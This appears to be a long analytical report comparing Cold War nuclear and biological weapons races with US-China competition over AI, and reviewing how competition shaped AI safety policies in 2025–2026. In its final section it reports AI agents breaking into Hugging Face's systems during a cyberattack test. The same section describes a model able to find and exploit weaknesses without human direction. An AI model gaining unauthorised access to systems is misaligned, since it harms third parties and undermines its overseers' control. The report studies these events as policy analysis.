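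Mayak stored its most radioactive waste in underground steel tanks that needed constant cooling. Some of their monitoring instruments failed in the first years, and nobody gave the tanks much attention because the plant's purpose was to make plutonium. On 29 September 1957, one tank overheated and exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. It released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived.

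In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Kate Brown writes that Mayak had no plan for a nuclear emergency. Soldiers in protective suits told farmers to bury their crops, and children helped with their bare hands. The authorities evacuated three villages within ten days, but left others in place for a year or more and never evacuated some. The first book about the disaster appeared in the United States in 1979.

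The race was only part of the cause. Kosenko's account includes many mistakes by people who did not understand radiation. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a study of Mayak workers' doses, attributes those doses to inadequate knowledge and notes that they were much larger than at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Hanford had also hurried, and it released most of its radioactive iodine in its first few years, when it too processed fuel after short cooling. The Soviet plant's much worse record therefore probably owes a lot to the state's ability to expose prisoners and conscripts to radiation without having to answer for it.

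Secrecy added to the danger. Doctors could not see their patients' radiation doses before 1954. Managers may also have hidden plutonium from their superiors because they feared missing production targets. In March 1953 a supervisor poured plutonium solution into a container without knowing that it already held five litres, which set off a chain reaction. He survived but lost both legs. Kosenko relays a senior official's explanation that managers had kept the extra plutonium in case production fell short.

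### A treaty that one side broke

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned them but had no inspection system. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme soon afterwards, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

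In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without knowing the filter was missing. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

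The convention may have made the programme more dangerous in one respect, because a state that has promised to have no such weapons cannot admit to an accident with them. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without being told the truth about the infection.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The most ambitious attempt to prevent a nuclear race came in March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A group of American officials and advisers proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries would not have to trust each other's intentions, because any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would itself be a violation.

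Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and arrange controls later.

Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and halt its own work while the United States still had bombs. It would also have no veto, though it could expect to lose most votes. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

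The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. The Soviet Union's first experimental reactor began a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. A few days later, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

Historians disagree about whether a better American offer, with concessions on timing, would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

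### Limits that rivals accepted

Rivals accepted some limits once both had large arsenals. In 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. American officials described the idea publicly that year, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since Soviet locks would make Americans safer too. Neither country needed a treaty to adopt the locks, because each was safer with them whatever the other did.

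Some commanders disliked anything that might delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, though the Air Force denied it. If he was right, the military had defeated a safety measure the president wanted because it feared responding too slowly.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from such tests had alarmed people in many countries, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet leaders. The treaty still allowed underground tests because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. It reduced fallout, but the arms race continued, and both countries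 went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty.

The first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both sides could check compliance by satellite, a technology that had helped to end the missile gap. But the freeze did not cover warheads, which satellites could not count, so it pushed the two sides to compete by fitting several warheads to their missiles.

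### Do arms races cause war?

Some early research suggested a very strong connection between arms races and war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had split large wars into many pairs of opponents, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such pairs and used a different measure of an arms race. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most of the wars in his sample had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample later found a link between build-ups and war among major powers before the Second World War, but not afterwards.

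It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect one. A race might therefore come before a war without making it more likely. Researchers also disagree about how fast both sides must arm for it to count as a race. Nuclear weapons may have ended the link between arms races and war by making war too destructive, but the main evidence for this is a single case, the Cold War.

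Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that racing can be a sensible choice for a state that only wants security, for example when attack is easier than defence or when new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete. He also thinks many past races wasted money and made war more likely. These studies offer no simple forecast for AI, and they leave out much of the harm in this history. A race can kill a state's own people without leading to war, as happened at Mayak and Sverdlovsk, and a dataset of wars doesn't include those deaths.

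### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear programme needed uranium and enormous factories, so the lack of such factories was good evidence that Germany had no bomb. AI data centres are also enormous, but it is much harder to tell what they are for. An international authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium. A similar authority over the most advanced chips might only delay the spread of superintelligence, because thieves can copy software and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to run on ordinary hardware eventually.

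Forecasters overestimated the number of Soviet missiles by a factor of 50 or more, and AI is harder to count than missiles. A government could overestimate a rival's AI, but it could also miss a real advance. Groves's demand for certainty kept the Manhattan Project going until the enemy had almost surrendered, so governments would do well to decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down.

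States ran the programmes that caused the worst accidents described here, but private companies lead AI development. Rendall and colleagues note that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear race. Customers can complain about a company's product, and an employee who resigns can usually say why, which Rotblat could not do. Companies also have reasons to hide failures, but a state that took over their work could classify it and make disclosure a crime. Mayak is therefore a stronger warning about a secret national project than about AI companies as they operate now.

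Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has no goals and does not resist its owner, a superintelligent system could escape control and threaten the leaders who ordered it as well as everyone else. That danger might make leaders careful, but the historical evidence is mixed. Fallout over their own countries helped persuade leaders to sign the test ban. But Kurchatov handled radioactive fuel himself, and the danger to him did not stop the work. Leaders seem to respond to a shared danger when they can see the harm and are not afraid of falling behind. With superintelligence, the first clear evidence of harm might come too late for them to act.

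Mayak did become safer. Average radiation doses fell steadily after 1953 and in recent decades have been no more than 5 milligrays a year. Its operators could learn from accidents because people survived to study them and change the rules. That would not be possible after an irreversible loss of control over advanced AI, so developers would have to find the equivalent of the missing filter or the broken gauge beforehand.

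The coded locks may be the most useful precedent, because rivals could adopt them without giving up any weapons or letting inspectors in. Rendall and colleagues similarly think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail, since it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments would have to decide which results they could safely share with a rival.

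## Whether the United States and China are racing

In the late 1950s the United States hurried to close a missile gap that did not exist. It could repeat the mistake with AI if China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, and China could misjudge the United States in the same way.

### What would count as evidence

A government that wants AI for economic growth will build many of the same data centres as one that wants to reach superintelligence before its rival does. The useful evidence of a race is therefore behaviour that would make little sense for a government interested only in growth.

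Declared aims are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of a race, because a president can win votes by promising victory and a government that was racing in secret might well deny it. Public spending is better evidence if it goes to a state programme whose stated purpose is AGI than if it goes to electricity and data centres, which any industry can use. Secrecy is stronger evidence than declarations or spending, because a country that hides its research gives up customers, publications and foreign colleagues.

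Controls on technology also cost money in lost sales. A government that expected the next few years to settle who dominates the world would not sell its rival the chips it needs to catch up, even at a large profit. Each side's reactions to the other's moves matter most, since a race consists of them, but they are very hard to establish from outside. Historians know why Leslie Groves continued with the atomic bomb because they have read his papers, but they have not yet read the equivalent papers from today's Washington or Beijing.

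### The United States

The most explicit American call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, was "racing to and acquiring" AGI. But the commission can only make recommendations, and private companies still build the leading American systems.

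*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the commission's proposal and considers who would own and pay for such a project and how to protect it from spies. It warns that private laboratories may be right that superintelligence is close, and that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones. The argument is driven by fear of a rival, but as much by fear of theft as by fear of China's own research.

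The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is called "Winning the Race", but it is less clear about what winning would mean. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. That fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, in which a racing state avoids rules that might slow its developers. Much of the rest of the plan, such as faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies, would also suit a country competing for markets.

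President Trump's statements are more combative. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, he also wrote that China alone was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. By November he sounded a little more cautious. At a summit in Shenzhen, he said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it", according to the American broadcaster VOA. But VOA also reports that he opposes any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it.

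These statements show that he wants the United States to stay ahead, but it is less clear what he wants it to lead in. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so when he boasts about leading the world in it, he may mean chatbots and data centres. He also does not speak for the whole government. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

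Americans who fear China give fairly consistent reasons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argues that China steals technology and has talented people, political will and patient investors, so the main thing it lacks is the best chips. It also argues that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, American economic and military dominance would disappear. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to keep those chips out of China.

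The best evidence that the United States is racing is that it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. But in December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Rendall and colleagues think the repeated loosening of the controls suggests that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

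Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the sales by arguing that the critics' worries depend on superintelligence being close. If it is not, strict controls may achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article's evidence, that AI progress had levelled off, is now outdated. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose cyberattack capabilities were unprecedented according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

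The conditional argument still helps in judging the government's behaviour. Officials who license H200 sales presumably do not expect those chips to decide who rules the world in a few years. They might think superintelligence is far away, that an H200 is too weak to matter, or that Chinese firms will be slower to make their own chips if they depend on American ones. Selling chips to keep Chinese firms dependent would be sensible in a contest for markets but risky in a race to superintelligence.

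American reactions to China fit the idea of a race more closely. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, starts from an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. On a visit to Washington, she asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning.

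Qian blames this on Americans misreading the evidence. They mistake China's ambitions for achievements, count resources that add little to frontier AI, and treat a few impressive examples as typical of the whole country. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. The pattern resembles the missile gap. Her evidence about motives is informal, drawn from conversations and public debate rather than government records.

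### China

China's best-known official AI plan is about using AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" initiative in August 2025. According to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets without training the world's most capable model.

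The government has since worried about the side effects. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville describes guidance that the State Council issued on 24 October 2026 to keep the initiative "employment-friendly". The council told local authorities to favour AI in hazardous jobs and jobs with too few workers, to be "steady and cautious" in labour-intensive industries, and to assess the risk to jobs before approving projects likely to cause major employment shocks. These instructions are meant to slow the use of AI, but they do not limit how fast Chinese laboratories can develop new models.

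Public money is harder to interpret. In a speech to the Politburo in January 2026, later printed in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Xi Jinping called for state-led innovation and more financial support for future industries. Al Jazeera's *الصين تعيد تعريف القوة الصناعية* lists AI among these industries, along with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion and 6G communications. Xi described the big state-owned companies as the national team for innovation. The state is directing innovation on a large scale, but it is spreading the effort over several technologies and does not make AGI the goal.

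Computing power comes closer to a race. In October 2026 the Party and the State Council published guidelines for an integrated national computing network. A week later *Qiushi* published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, which Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reproduces in Chinese with a translation. Liu calls computing power a matter of national security, because a shortage would hold back the AI industry, manufacturing and even defence.

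Liu proposes connecting computing centres all over China so that they can work together. He reports tests in which centres 2,000 kilometres apart trained AI models at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. If those results hold up in ordinary use, China could partly make up for its shortage of advanced chips by pooling the ones it has. American export controls are one cause of that shortage, so the network looks like a response to a rival's move. On the day the article appeared, however, Xi visited a computing hub and warned against disorderly expansion, which suggests that speed is not his only concern.

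Chinese officials see AI as a contest with the United States. Mint reports that in September, while Americans argued over warnings of catastrophe, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground between the two countries. Beijing defended its pace and showed no sign of slowing while the United States kept improving its own systems. Chinese engineers told Mint they were still months or more behind, and an existential threat seemed remote to some of them.

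The Chinese authorities have acknowledged the danger. In 2025 the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. He also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a remark Mint reads as aimed at the American chip controls.

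A country's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. A country that is behind has less reason to pause, because it expects the leader to reach dangerous systems first. It may also suspect that a pause would keep it behind permanently. China's refusal would be stronger evidence if it continued after the United States had offered to stop as well.

Some Chinese experts want a slower pace. In an interview with the People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the AI scientist Zeng Yi warned against letting AI development become an arms race. He said one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but thought that making it safe for everyone would require international cooperation. He would rather slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than rush for quick results. The interview shows that a scientist can say this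 in the Party's newspaper, but not that the government agrees with him.

Company leaders have become bolder over the past year. In January 2026, the heads and top researchers of several Chinese laboratories met in Beijing, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates their discussion. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, said that Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable. He said they could usually master a proven method within months, but few would risk working on an untested one. He also named the machines that print advanced chips as a main bottleneck. His description fits a country following closely behind the leader much better than one trying to reach advanced AI first.

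By November some of the same companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. In the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That distinction may not last, because recursive self-improvement is what would drive an intelligence explosion.

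The Party's own language also changed in November, when its journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

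The article could signal either caution or competition. Leaders who fear losing control have a reason to hold back, and in the models of the race this fear makes mutual restraint possible. But the article may also persuade some leaders who never believed in an intelligence explosion that one could happen, which would give them a reason to race for it. Whether Chinese policy becomes more cautious or more competitive probably depends a good deal on what Chinese leaders think the United States is doing.

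### Who tells the story of a race

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks so partly because Chinese leaders, at least in public, do not talk or behave as though they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

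The other part concerns who gains. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies as power brokers in the AI race. Rendall and colleagues draw on it in attributing much of the lobbying to the industry. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat, as the US Air Force arguably did with Soviet missiles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that persuades the government that such actions are important can hope for fewer rules at home and obstacles for its foreign competitors.

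However, the claim that the United States and China are racing could be true even if people have a commercial motive for making it, and some of them probably believe it. The industry's interests also conflict, since American AI developers benefit when Chinese laboratories cannot buy good chips, while chipmakers want to sell to those laboratories. Commercial interest can explain why the claim spread so widely, but judging whether China is racing requires evidence of what China is doing.

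The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that intentions can change much faster than capabilities. A government can decide to race in one meeting, but building data centres and chip factories and training researchers takes years. China could acquire these for ordinary economic reasons and still have them if its leaders later decided to race. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

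The two countries may be very close in some areas. Colville reports that the Chinese company Moonshot built a model that scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber-related material from its data. One benchmark does not measure general capability, but the result suggests that American planners cannot count on a comfortable lead in a field that matters for security. Chinese attitudes also moved within a single year, from Yao's remarks in January to the *Qiushi* article in November. Restrained public statements are weak evidence that a country is not racing, because a country that meant to race would have good reason to hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons.

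This reply justifies watching China closely and guarding American laboratories, but it is a poor argument for racing because Beijing could use it at least as well. The United States has greater capability and has made more aggressive statements, so a Chinese official who judged rivals by capability alone would have to conclude that China should speed up at once. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

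If China decided to race for superintelligence, there would probably be signs before it succeeded. As long as advanced chips are scarce, it would have to take them from other users and concentrate them in a few places. Its leading laboratories might stop publishing their models, or well-known researchers might stop appearing at conferences. None of these signs would be conclusive, but if the American government listed them in advance, it would be less likely to mistake a new factory or a bold speech for evidence of a race.

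On present evidence, the United States speaks as if it were in a race with China but does not consistently act that way, since it sells China some of the chips it says will decide the outcome. China is working hard to catch up, mainly in AI for its economy and armed forces, and has not made superintelligence a public goal. Each country is reacting to the other over chips and computing power, which is how a security dilemma starts. Neither is known to be running anything like the secret state project, devoted to a single goal, that the 2024 commission had in mind.

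### Talks between the two governments

The two countries have been negotiating while they compete. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow reports that two months later they had announced few details.

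Some of the American interest in these talks is competitive. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking lets the United States see where China's AI is going, what has failed and where it is vulnerable. She also spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities. A Chinese negotiator who reads her remarks may become more guarded, which would make the talks less useful for safety.

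Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had discussed a formal channel for AI risks. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that his examples of these risks included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Each country can fear both dangers without blaming the other, which may be why the talks began there.

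Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
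| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The accounts differ slightly on the date, since the White House's wording allows for a meeting before November. They also use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council's text does not use it. This would matter only if the two governments later disagreed about which systems the agreement covers, which could easily happen because both texts give so little detail.

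InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would reveal. The White House also did not name the agencies responsible, according to Arab 48, so an official who learned of a dangerous incident the next day would not have known whom to call.

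Specialists have suggested how to fill these gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

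A working channel could keep an accident from turning into a war. In RAND's war game about rogue AI agents, some players blamed China for an attack that no state had ordered, and a prompt message from Beijing might have helped, provided the Americans believed it. But the channel would not slow either country's research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles, so the September agreement is not evidence that the United States and China have stopped racing. The agreement also lacks the inspections and penalties that would help make a joint pause stable. McGuire thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than this.

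Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's official record of the meeting is short and, according to jacquesthibs, adds little. Guardrails could mean anything from shared technical standards to a limit on what companies may build. Trump's hostility to regulation makes a binding limit seem unlikely.

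Bessent was more specific, telling the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. The claim therefore rests on the word of one American official, whereas in 2024 both governments included the nuclear commitment in their own summaries.

Bessent's version is broader than the nuclear commitment but much vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who has four seconds to approve a target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that under wartime pressure, commanders could come to rely on the AI's recommendations unless someone had clearly defined which decisions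 humans must make. He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error might start or prolong a war. That would give the two sides a list of decisions they could negotiate over and put in writing.

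## How competition has affected safety decisions since 2025

People who believe there is a race to superintelligence may take less care, even if no country is racing. The formal models predict this, and governments and developers have now made enough decisions to compare with the prediction. The most useful decisions to examine are those that weakened, delayed or dropped a safeguard.

In some of these cases, the people responsible said they were responding to competition. In others they did not, but the timing and their incentives make that plausible. In still others, a rival was present but another explanation fits better, so the connection seems coincidental. Even a stated reason may not be the real one, since a company that finds a safeguard too expensive may prefer to blame reckless competitors.

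### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites competition as a reason for the change, which it presents as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments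 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gan's model supports this argument only in part. In the model, a laboratory that slows down alone still lowers the risk somewhat, whereas Anthropic fears that pausing alone could raise it.

Anthropic changed the policy because it thought a rival might force it to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

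Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, as "currently not possible".

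Competition could still be a cause despite these difficulties. A company without rivals could wait until the safeguards existed, although it would lose revenue in the meantime. Anthropic expected others to overtake it if it waited.

In the new policy, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what competitors do. It makes no such promise for the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
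|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Protection at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
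| Competitors are close and lack strong safeguards | No specific commitment | No promise |

A close race against careless rivals is also where Armstrong's model predicts the least caution. Anthropic has therefore limited its promise to delay to situations where it would give up the least by keeping it.

Even before the change, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they also point to an escape clause in earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A member of Anthropic's staff likewise says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published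 on the day of the change, that the company could always revise its commitments, but concedes that readers could easily have thought they were binding.

Williams and Freund think the main difference is in Anthropic's default. The company used to promise strong safeguards but reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. On balance they prefer the new policy, because a company that kept the old pledge while relying on its exception would be tempted to understate the risk it was adding. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have caused an outcry and a report that admits the risk probably would not.

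Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and lowered its commitments for future models. It now lists protection against theft by states as a recommendation for the whole industry. An earlier version of its policy also required a full case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The equivalent threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic only recommends a strong safety argument at that point. Competition is a plausible explanation for moving that threshold, but a poor one for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, since Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may think these weapons are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

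### Permission to relax

In April 2025, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer.

The clause makes competition a stated reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards, which it might do later. The promise to stay more protective than other developers should prevent a spiral, but only if companies can judge each other's safeguards accurately. If two developers had the same clause and each underestimated the other's precautions, both could relax a little while believing they were still the safer of the two. Each could then treat the other's change as a reason to relax again.

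Companies also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed it. California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks for their own rules. But companies could also copy a retreat, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

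### Governments in a hurry

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Within days he signed a new order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, citing competition as one reason.

Trump partly reversed himself in June 2026 with an order that revived government review of powerful models before their release. The signed order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had been due to sign the longer version in May but put it off after objections from industry, including from David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order. Competition is a plausible reason for the shorter review, since two extra months matter more to a company whose rivals are about to launch, though a company with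 no rivals would also dislike the delay.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US defence department treated military AI as a race and told its staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The department thus gave a reason to tolerate less safety, but the strategy alone does not show which tests or safeguards the armed forces later skipped.

The department also wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, though it said it had kept similar limits. Anthropic later sued.

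The officials mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they lawfully buy. They could have argued this without a foreign rival, so it is plausible, but only an inference, that a race with China influenced them. Competition between suppliers clearly mattered, because the department could punish Anthropic more easily when another company was ready to replace it.

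The dispute reached a crisis in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the timing is probably a coincidence. Anthropic kept its usage limits, which it would have given up if it had wanted to satisfy the department.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always outweighed caution, no developer would stop training while its rivals continued. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyberattack skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's report on the incident, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

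On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of its work on cybersecurity and on Astra, its next model, would stay on hold until it met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety research at OpenAI, said the affected staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

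OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI could have used that computing power for its next model, which suggests that speed was not its only concern.

The first pause was short, however, and OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company began releasing it on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

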